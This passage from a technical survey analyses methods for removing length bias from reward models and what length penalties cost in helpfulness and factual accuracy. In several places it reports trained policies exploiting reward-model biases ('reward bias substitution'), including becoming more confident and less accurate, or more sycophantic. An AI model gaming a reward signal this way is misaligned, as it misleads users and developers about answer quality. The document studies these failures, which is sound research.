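### Indifference to length and a preference for brevity

Most of these methods are meant to remove the length bias b from the reward and keep the quality q, so that length alone doesn't change the reward. A reward can also be designed to favour shorter answers.

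Removing length bias from the reward has a different effect from rewarding brevity. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 100 tokens longer. If the reward doesn't depend on length, the optimal policy keeps their relative odds the same as under the reference policy. Training then no longer lengthens answers, but it doesn't shorten a wordy starting model's answers unless the raters disliked the extra words. A developer who wants answers shorter than the starting model's also has to reward brevity.

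### Balancing and filtering pairs

To balance a dataset, a developer groups answer pairs by their difference in length and discards pairs from each group until the longer and shorter answers win equally often. Suppose 100 pairs differ by 40 to 50 tokens and the longer answer won 73 of them. The developer keeps all 27 pairs in which the shorter answer won and a random 27 of the other 73, losing 46 judgments.

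The loss of data is the smaller problem. If raters choose the longer answer in a given pair with probability p, and the developer keeps a share k of the longer answer's wins, the log-odds in the remaining data are

$$\log\frac{k\,p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log k$$

Here k is 27/73, so log k is about −1. Balancing therefore subtracts about one point from the longer answer's score in every pair in the group, whatever the answers contain. This has the same effect as a length margin that treats the whole preference for longer answers as bias. If raters chose the longer answers for their content, a reward model trained on the balanced pairs will learn to reward the content and penalize the length.

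Something like this may have happened in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), which balanced WebGPT in groups 10 tokens wide. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.11. The policy trained on the balanced reward wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 for the starting model and 261 for a policy trained on the uncorrected reward. When GPT-4o compared answers from the balanced and uncorrected policies, it preferred the balanced policy's in 25% of cases and the uncorrected policy's in 45%. Since GPT-4o showed almost no preference for padding in the tests described earlier, the balanced policy probably lost many of those comparisons because its answers left out content. Balancing did better in Singhal and colleagues' experiment on Stack, so its effect depends on the dataset.

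Filtering discards every pair whose answers differ greatly in length, regardless of which answer was preferred. This avoids choosing pairs by their outcome, but it removes comparisons such as a full proof against a single sentence, which are the best evidence that some prompts need long answers. The reward model then has to extrapolate when a policy starts producing answers of very different lengths. Filtering also doesn't correct any bias in the remaining pairs.

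### Adding pairs with a shorter winner

A developer can add pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred, rather than discard judgments. For example, the developer can have a language model pad a good answer, then label the original as better. This keeps all the raters' judgments, but the new labels reflect the developer's assumption that the padding is worthless.

Such a label also teaches a preference for brevity, not indifference. To teach indifference, the developer could include the pair twice with opposite labels. If d is the difference in reward between the two versions, the combined loss is

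$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest at d = 0. For filler that wastes the reader's time, a preference for the original is reasonable. For a harmless restatement, the two-label version may be closer to what readers think.

Some evidence suggests that targeted pairs help. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested ten leading reward models of the time and found severe length bias in eight. One of the two exceptions was Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM, whose developers had generated training pairs to counter several known biases. The ten models also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. This approach can also overcorrect, as it did with the newer reward models in *One Bias After Another*, whose training data was curated against verbosity.

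### Length as an instruction

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), Yuan and colleagues argue that many prompts have no correct length. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the reader is using a phone or a laptop. Their method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), puts a word limit in the prompt, so the model learns to follow a stated limit instead of inferring a length.

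LIFT makes two new pairs from each existing pair whose answers differ by at least 10 words. One has a word limit 10 words above the length of the longer answer, so both answers comply and the original label stands. The other has a limit drawn at random between the two lengths, so only the shorter answer complies and is always preferred. For example, if a 120-word answer beat a 60-word one, it still wins under a limit of 130 words but loses under a limit of 90. Without the pairs in which both answers comply, the model could learn that any limit calls for the shortest possible answer.

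Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 pairs. The longer answer had won in 1,894 and the shorter in 1,083; the other 223 were too close in length to use. The method produced 5,954 new pairs with length limits in their prompts, and by its own rule it should have reversed the winner in 1,894 of them. The paper gives 1,083, apparently the count of shorter winners by mistake. A reversed pair no longer records which answer was better, or by how much. An excellent answer one word over the limit loses to a poor one that complies. But the model also trains on the original pairs, which preserve the raters' judgments for prompts without a limit.

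The sample answers show that a model can meet a length limit without being helpful. Asked for help with nicer handwriting in at most 40 words, the trained model gives several tips in 31 words. With a limit of 20, it uses 12 words to say it would be happy to help and gives no tips. Without a limit, it writes 456 words, so LIFT doesn't necessarily make a model's ordinary answers concise.

On a version of AlpacaEval with word limits, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49% of its answers in 2024. According to a survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), models trained with LIFT broke the limits much less often, won more comparisons, and did no worse on standard tasks. The higher win rates don't by themselves show better writing, since any answer over the limit loses automatically. GPT-4 Turbo won 29% of all its comparisons, but about 58% of those in which it stayed within the limit. Llama3-8B-Instruct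 exceeded the limit 7% of the time and won about 24% of the comparisons in which it stayed within it.

### Product of experts

The remaining methods keep the raters' labels and try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two models together. The main one has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million, has a higher learning rate, and receives input with added random noise, which disrupts the meaning of the text but leaves its length visible. The small model should therefore learn little besides simple cues such as length.

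In a *product of experts*, two models' probabilities multiply, so their log-odds add. Suppose the small model favours the longer answer by one point of log-odds, and raters chose that answer. If the main model still gives both answers equal odds, the combined model predicts the raters' choice with a probability of 73%. The pair's weight in the gradient is then 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the main model learns less from it. If raters chose the shorter answer, the weight is 0.73. This works like the length margin in R-DPO, except that the small model learns the size of the margin. After training, the developer discards the small model and scores the policy's answers with the main model alone.

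Shen and colleagues reported better performance that didn't depend on answer length. But the loss doesn't restrict the small model to learning length. It could also learn other crude features, or the justified part of the preference for longer answers. Discarding the small model would then remove useful credit as well as bias.

### ODIN

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, told the model explicitly which part should represent length. Their reward model has two output layers, or *heads*, on top of the same language model. One gives a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices, while two further terms push the heads apart:

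$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_L\big) + \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$$

Here Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and ρ is the correlation with length within a training batch. The middle term trains the length head's scores to correlate with length and the quality head's scores not to. Training computes this term separately for the preferred and dispreferred answers. The last term keeps the heads' weights, W_Q and W_L, at right angles, so that they use different features. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

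On a test set from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written and human-rated conversations, the correlation between quality score and length was close to zero. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy changed in opposite directions depending on which answer had won:

| Reward model | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won |
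|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

These results suggest that ODIN was still far from indifferent to length and chose the longer answer more often than the raters did. Raters preferred the longer answer in about 66% of the test pairs. That share and the accuracies in the table imply that the uncorrected model picked the longer answer about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%.

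The near-zero correlation between length and score can hide a bias toward longer answers because it compares answers to different prompts. Suppose hard questions get long answers with low scores and easy questions get short answers with high scores. The overall correlation can then be zero even if the longer of two answers to the same question always scores higher. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the reward model's predictions of which answer raters prefer, so training can lower the correlation this way without reducing the bias.

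Chen and colleagues also trained policies and compared their quality at equal average length. For answers of at least 210 tokens, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with the uncorrected reward, including versions with a length penalty. Eight college students also rated the ODIN policies' answers higher when lengths were matched at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. The starting model's answers were already 220 tokens long, so these results support using ODIN to avoid extra length, but not to make answers shorter than before.

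### Subtracting the length trend

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They collect many scored answers, plot score against length, and fit a curve r̂(ℓ) for the typical score at each length. The corrected difference between two answers is

$$\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\hat{r}(|y_1|) - \hat{r}(|y_2|)\big]$$

*Local regression* fits the curve by drawing a separate line through the points around each length, giving nearer points more weight. The method requires no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

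With five invented answers, a straight line is enough. Their best-fitting line is 0.5 + 0.005ℓ:

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Trend | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen: dose and ulcer warning | 100 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Proof with a missing step | 200 | 1.9 | 1.5 | +0.4 |
| Ibuprofen: same content plus reassurance | 300 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Letter of complaint | 400 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
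| Complete proof | 500 | 3.1 | 3.0 | +0.1 |

The correction helps with the ibuprofen question. The padded answer originally scored 0.7 higher than the shorter one, and it scores 0.3 lower once the length trend is subtracted. But subtracting the same trend also moves the complete proof from 1.2 above the incomplete one to 0.3 below it.

The proof loses because the method assumes that answers of any two lengths have the same true quality on average, a strict form of the premise that extra length doesn't make answers better. If longer answers are better on average, the fitted trend includes both that difference in quality and the bias, and subtracting the trend removes both. Huang and colleagues let the developer scale the correction. In the example, subtracting between 70% and 80% of the trend would rank both pairs correctly, but the developer could only know that by judging the answers independently.

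In the 2024 results, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 across 33 reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, rose by an average of 3.1 points when Huang and colleagues combined the calibration with a length penalty. When they chose pairs for DPO using calibrated scores instead of uncorrected ones, length-controlled win rates were about 9.5 points higher for models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 points higher for those based on Gemma-2-9b-it.

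Unlike a fixed penalty, calibration also adapts to each reward model's scale. Huang and colleagues measured how much the scores changed when the same model answered briefly, normally or in detail. For one reward model, Eurus-RM-7b, the variation was 38% with a penalty of 0.001 per character and 12% with calibration. The penalty was too small for the range of that model's scores.

Like ODIN, however, the calibration pools answers to different prompts. *One Bias After Another* retested it by sampling 64 answers to each prompt and having the reward model choose among them. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and for four of the five reward models the calibrated scores favoured shorter answers. A policy learns from comparisons within prompts, so a low pooled correlation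 is weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on. In a further 2026 test, calibration failed under optimisation.

### Removing a length direction

*One Bias After Another* proposes a correction inside the reward model. For each answer, the model computes a long list of numbers, h, its final *activations*, from which the last layer calculates the score. The researchers took mathematics problems with a concise and a verbose version of the same correct solution. The average difference between the activations for the two versions, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove that component from every answer:

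$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

If the last layer is linear with weights w, the score changes by −(w·p)(p·h). The same operation can therefore correct a bias in either direction, lowering the scores of verbose answers when the model rewards verbosity (w·p is positive) and raising them when it penalises verbosity (w·p is negative). The comparison behind the operation holds the question fixed.

The test asked each reward model to choose a correct solution over an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477. These are the accuracies before and after the correction:

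| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The old DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. It scored 83.7% on verbose correct solutions only because they were longer. The correction removed that advantage but didn't give the model any ability to check mathematics. The other four models had the opposite problem. AllenAI-Llama-8B often scored a wrong answer above a verbose right one, and the correction closed about three quarters of the gap between its two accuracies. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was not statistically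 significant.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to new math problems, the correction brought the correlation with length within prompts close to zero and raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose 3.6 points, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. For the newer models, the correction seems to do little harm, but it also showed little benefit when they chose among ordinary answers.

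The direction may also represent more than length. A language model made the verbose solutions by adding explanation, detail and context, so removing the direction could also lower the reward for useful explanation. Mathematical solutions can be checked against a correct answer, but *One Bias After Another* acknowledges that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure for open-ended questions.

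### Prompts that need long answers

All of these corrections treat length alike whatever the prompt, which is why the trend in the worked example demoted the complete proof. Bu and colleagues try to fix this by letting the prompt decide how much length should count. They keep both of ODIN's heads and add a third, g, which looks only at the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

Suppose r_Q is the corrected score in the example and r_L is the fitted trend. If g is 1 for the proof, the complete version regains its lead of 1.2. If g is 0.1 for the ibuprofen question, the padded answer regains only 0.1 and still loses by 0.2.

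Nobody tells the model which prompts need long answers. It learns g from the same preference pairs, by finding the kinds of prompt for which raters tended to choose the longer answer. Bu and colleagues compared the result with the other methods on WebGPT, using Vicuna-7B:

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
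| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% |

The adaptive model lost some accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was preferred and gained more on pairs where the shorter one was. A policy trained on it averaged 228 tokens per answer, compared with 261 for the uncorrected policy. GPT-4o preferred its answers in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy's in 28%. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens, winning 28% of comparisons and losing 31%.

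Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which the longer answer won "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral". The labels depend only on which answer won, although the names suggest that the questions differ in how much detail they need. If a hurried rater chose a padded answer about ibuprofen over a shorter one, the pair still counts as length-sensitive. High accuracy on such pairs therefore doesn't show that the model can detect when a question needs a longer answer.

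There is better evidence that g responds to the prompt. Bu and colleagues took questions from four online forums, on academia, cooking, baking and law, and lengthened one answer to each while shortening the other. The effect on the adaptive model's choices varied between forums roughly in line with the correlation between human ratings and length. But this shows only that the model agrees with the raters' habits, which may be biased.

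The gain in accuracy was not consistent elsewhere. The adaptive model was more accurate than the uncorrected one on part of the Anthropic dialogues (65.1% against 63.4%), but less accurate on Stack (59.1% against 60.7%) and when built on Llama-3-8B (63.3% against 64.5%) or Vicuna-13B (62.9% against 63.3%). It was still more accurate than balancing and ODIN in every case. Bu and colleagues attribute lost accuracy to overcorrection, but, as with R-DPO's accuracy gap, it may only reflect bias in the raters, so we can't tell from these accuracies whether g is too large or too small.

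A prompt may also give little sign of how much its answer needs to include. "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" looks like a question with a one-word answer, so g would probably be low for it. Only the quality head can then reward the warning about ulcers, and only if the raters recognised its value.

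## What shorter answers cost in helpfulness

A developer can shorten answers by changing the loss, the labels or the reward model. The shorter answers may leave out content readers needed, depending on how much of the original length was padding and what else the training changed.

### The frontier between length and quality

For a given model, let Q(L) be the highest average quality that any policy could reach while writing L tokens on average:

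$$Q(L) = \max_{\pi\,:\;\mathbb{E}[|y|] = L}\; \mathbb{E}[\,q(x,y)\,]$$

This curve is the length-quality frontier. It rises steeply at first because very short answers leave out things readers need. It then flattens and eventually falls, because only padding is left to add, and padding lowers quality by wasting the reader's time.

Suppose the frontier is at a quality of 5 out of 10 for 100 tokens and 7 for 200 tokens. A model that writes 300-token answers with a quality of 6 can drop 100 tokens of padding and still score at least 6, which moves it toward the frontier. If the model is already on the frontier at 200 tokens, cutting its answers to 100 moves it along the frontier and lowers quality by 2 points, even if the training works perfectly. With a badly chosen penalty, the 100-token answers might have a quality of only 3. Brevity then accounts for 2 of the 4 lost points, and the training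 accounts for the other 2.

If a developer maximises quality minus a penalty of λ per token, the best answer length L is where the slope of the quality curve Q(L) equals λ. Readers benefit most at the top of the curve, where the slope is zero. A penalty that more than cancels the reward's own length bias therefore makes answers too short for readers, though a developer may accept some loss of quality to save computing costs.

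A developer can separate the effect of brevity from damage done during training by telling a model trained without the length penalty to write equally short answers. If those are better than the penalised model's answers, brevity alone can't explain the loss of helpfulness.

### A penalty that lowered factual accuracy

The most direct evidence that rewarding shorter answers reduces helpfulness comes from Lamparth and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model minus λ for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models at each setting, each with a different random seed.

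They then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The model gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is right, and another language model checks the guess against the known answer. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a correct guess has a higher stated probability than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean stated confidence is no better than chance at separating correct guesses from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

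| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
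| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |

With the penalty at λ = 8, answers were 17% shorter than without it, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points. Models trained without a penalty did about as well as the starting model, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the loss. With λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance.

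The size of the loss is uncertain. With 1,000 questions, a single model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, yet the interval at λ = 8 is 23 points wide. Most of that width must come from differences between the four training runs. The penalty may have badly damaged some of these models and barely affected others.

The penalty was also very strong. At λ = 8, an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival must score 8 points higher to break even. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 8-point lead means that raters would choose the longer answer 99.97% of the time. Even at λ = 4, the figure is 98%. An R-DPO penalty of 0.01 per token requires a lead of only one point, which corresponds to raters choosing the longer answer 73% of the time.

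Training without a length penalty added only 12 tokens to the starting model's answers, perhaps partly because training cut every answer off at 256 tokens. That left little excess length to remove, so the strong penalty made answers 11% shorter than the starting model's.

### Hedges and wrong answers

Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty removed expressions of uncertainty. "I'm not certain, but I believe" takes about seven tokens, so dropping it raises the reward by roughly half a point at λ = 8. Reward models already tend to favour confident answers. In one experiment Lamparth and colleagues cite, reward models scored the same response higher when it ended with a higher stated confidence. Other work they cite found that models write longer answers when they are uncertain, so a length penalty further rewards answers that sound confident.

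This explanation is plausible but incomplete. On TriviaQA, the model states its confidence as a number, and "90%" is no shorter than "60%", so the penalty doesn't directly favor the higher number. For the explanation to hold, a habit of hedging less in ordinary answers would have to carry over to the numbers.

Less hedging also doesn't explain why more of the guesses were wrong, since removing "I think" from "I think it's Canberra" leaves the same answer. Overconfidence, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase, and higher confidence for only 0.04. A model that became less accurate while its confidence stayed the same would show most of the same pattern.

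TriviaQA guesses are only a few words long whichever model writes them, and the unpenalised models got 56% of them right. Unless those models often reasoned before guessing, the fall to 41% after penalised training wasn't caused by shorter answers. The training damaged an ability that a model can keep while answering briefly. MMLU might not reveal the damage, because the model only has to choose a letter.

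Declining to answer would also lower accuracy, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure how often the models did so. They argue that it is unlikely to explain the result because rescaling the confidence scores wouldn't change the drops in accuracy and AUROC. But "I don't know" counts as wrong however confidence is scaled, so this argument doesn't rule out the explanation. The rise in stated confidence is better evidence against it.

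They tested one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Miao and colleagues (2025) provide some support. They applied the same kind of penalty to three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using PPO and a different reward model, and the penalised policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. But they found a different remaining problem, excessive caution, and didn't measure it against an unpenalised policy.

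It is also unclear whether DPO would have the same effect. At their ideal optimum, R-DPO and the penalised GRPO objective both apply a fixed penalty per token. In practice, R-DPO learns from existing answers, so its effect on confidence should depend on whether the shorter answers that raters preferred were also more confident. Ferrara and colleagues found a rise in Markdown use, which shows that R-DPO can change traits other than length, but they didn't measure confidence.

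### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for their result, in which correcting for one bias makes the model exploit another. To distinguish this from other outcomes, they ask whether true quality changed and whether any other unwanted trait did. A trait is unwanted if it gives no further information about an answer's quality once the prompt and the answer's other traits are known.

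| True quality | Other unwanted traits stayed the same | Another unwanted trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the penalty was too strong, in which case a weaker one would help, or because length carried useful information, in which case any penalty does harm. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing several weaker versions of a correction to find out which. If one of them improves on the uncorrected model, the original correction was too strong. They didn't test values of λ between 0 and 4, so their experiment doesn't show whether a mild penalty would have been harmless.

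They classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. It can't be a success because accuracy fell, but whether it counts as substitution or overcorrection depends on the rise in confidence, which was only 4 points. In either case, the practical advice for a developer is to use a weaker penalty and check factual accuracy.

The labels can also be misleading for length penalties. Suppose a penalty removes 100 tokens of padding without changing factual accuracy. If accuracy is the measure of true quality, this counts as a "silent non-op", although it may be exactly what the developer wanted. It counts as a success only if the measure of quality includes the reader's time.

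The same method of estimating a length correction from data may succeed when developers fit it to human judgments but fail when they fit it to an LLM judge's, because length correlates with different traits in the two datasets.

### Why fixed responses can't reveal the outcome

Reward-model benchmarks usually score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even given each response's true quality.

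The proof uses three traits, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The learned reward is their sum, while the true reward is quality alone. The correction removes length from the learned reward. The three traits are unrelated in the benchmark's responses, but they may be correlated in the answers of the policy a developer wants to train.

If the traits follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum with weights c, then the best policy under the KL objective shifts the average traits by Σc/β. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes the average of trait j by

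$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\, j)}{\beta}$$

The table shows four starting policies, with β and every trait's variance set to 1. The first two columns give the correlations of length with confidence and with quality.

| With confidence | With quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
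| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and benchmark responses, so their benchmark scores are the same. Only the starting policy differs. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if that policy's longer answers tend to be better and raises it if they tend to be worse.

The third row counts as "substitution" even though confidence falls, because the definition includes any change in another unwanted trait, in either direction. If the correlation were −0.5, as one would expect if longer answers hedge more, confidence would rise by 0.5 instead.

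A second weakness of benchmarks that only check rankings is that they don't measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. A length correction usually changes the spread of the rewards, so it can change how far the policy moves from its starting point without affecting ranking accuracy.

The theorem shows that fixed responses can mislead, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of selecting among sampled answers and 0.61 with the results of PPO. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a useful predictor, but not accurate enough to show that a particular correction is safe. The theorem also assumes that the benchmark's responses differ from the policy's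 own. If the benchmark's responses come from the starting policy and β is known, one can reweight them to estimate what training will do, though the estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

A second theorem shows that testing the trained policies is enough. The test compares answers from a policy trained with the correction and a policy trained without it, checking true quality and every other unwanted trait. This result follows directly from the definitions, so the theorem is less of an achievement than it sounds. It is hard to measure true quality and to list all the traits. For example, a test that covers only length, confidence and sycophancy can't rule out a change in formatting.

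This comparison also works for DPO methods, since it needs only the two finished models. The impossibility proof covers corrections applied directly to DPO's implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold for methods that change the loss, such as R-DPO, but don't prove it.

### Two corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues tested two of the published corrections described earlier, subtracting the length trend and removing the verbosity direction from the reward model's activations. They used *Best-of-N* selection, in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the highest-scoring one. They then compared the picks with and without the corrections.

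The AlpacaEval columns show length-controlled win rates, where 50% means the corrected reward model's picks were as good as the uncorrected one's. The last two columns show accuracy on GSM8K.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, trend subtracted | AlpacaEval, direction removed | GSM8K, uncorrected | GSM8K, trend subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
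| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

Subtracting the trend made the picks significantly worse on AlpacaEval for two reward models and better for two others. The corrected scores mostly favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, but on GSM8K they favoured longer ones among answers to the same prompt for all five reward models. This is possibly because difficult maths problems get long solutions with low scores, so the trend across problems slopes downward and subtracting it adds a bonus for length.

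Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a hidden failure of the correction. But the AlpacaEval effects are small, at most 1.8 points below parity, and the length-controlled win rate still varies somewhat with answer length. The 3.6-point loss on GSM8K is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Lamparth and colleagues also used one fixed correction strength for every reward model, although the correction's designers let users adjust it.

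Removing the direction did better for four of the five reward models, but it caused the largest loss in the table, for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer helped design that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Neither test measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so it's unclear whether the losses come from substitution or overcorrection.

### A survey of 30 works

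Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, many of them about length. For five of the works, including those behind the two corrections they had retested, they found evidence of lower quality in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better results from the trained or selected answers but hadn't checked enough other traits to count as certified successes. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

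R-DPO, one of the five, had its win rate on TL;DR fall from about 56% to about 45% with β = 0.05. This difference appears to be statistically significant, as Lamparth and colleagues estimate, although Park and colleagues called it insignificant. With 256 comparisons per model, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so the 11-point fall is 2.5 standard errors. However, this was one of several settings tested, each with a single training run. TL;DR summaries are also already short, so they have little padding to remove.

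Some of the 30 works may have succeeded, though none has a certified success. Certification requires evidence that no other unwanted trait changed, and few researchers have looked for such evidence. None of the 30 measured how much confidence the trained policy expressed in its answers, the trait that changed in the GRPO experiment.

### Length and agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might also increase when answers get shorter, because disagreeing usually requires giving reasons and agreeing takes few words. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer of every post to be at fault.

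An LLM judge marked whether each response endorsed the writer's behaviour. Responses that did were 124.5 characters shorter on average than responses that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). The models' separate one-word verdicts on the posts had no reliable association with the length of their full responses.

If 125 characters is roughly 30 tokens, a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would favour the typical endorsement by about 2.4 points. That could change which answer the training encourages. But the data is observational, and a model might write more to people it disagrees with for reasons that a penalty wouldn't affect.

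The GRPO experiment didn't find the expected increase. When a user questioned a correct answer, the models switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without a penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, compared with 65% for the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting rate was already too high to increase much. Giving in on a factual question may also differ from endorsing someone's conduct. Training that favors longer answers can also increase sycophancy, as in a study they cite where a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for verbosity became more sycophantic.

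### Where shorter answers did as well or better

The clearest results in favour of brevity come from mathematics, where a checker decides which answers are right. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with GR3, it scored 88.7% on MATH500 with 2,405 tokens per answer, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens when trained with plain GRPO. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, GR3 training gave 44.0% with 8,760 tokens, and plain GRPO gave 41.0% with 12,885. Their chat models also did as well as or better than those trained with plain GRPO, with answers about half as long.

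Several methods in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues raised length-controlled win rates while shortening answers. CDA, which adds preference pairs designed to separate length from content, raised the rate from 19.0% to 37.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model. RRM, which trains the reward model on responses taken from other prompts, raised it from 33.5% to 52.5% for Gemma-2-9B-it. FiMi-RM, which fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, improved it in all seven settings tested. Human judges also preferred the shorter answers of a policy that Shen and colleagues trained with a product of experts, by 57% to 43%, counting ties as half.

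These results are consistent with the loss on TriviaQA, because the experiments differ in at least three ways. First, the models had different amounts of excess length. Plain GRPO had doubled the length of the 8B chat model's answers, so GR3 had plenty to cut. The 3B Llama model's answers had grown by only 12 tokens, so a strong penalty soon had to remove more than the excess.

The penalties also differ in strength. Li, Lou and colleagues tuned GR3's penalty to protect a typical good answer, whereas a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens does not protect one.

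The remaining difference between the experiments is what they measure. Most of the favourable chat results are win rates from LLM judges, while the unfavourable GRPO result is accuracy on factual questions. Nobody has reported how the GR3 chat models do on TriviaQA, and Lamparth and colleagues don't report a win rate for their models. Both experiments might therefore show a good win rate and lower factual accuracy if both were measured. The mathematics results are evidence against a general loss of accuracy, but they test step-by-step problem solving rather than recall of facts.

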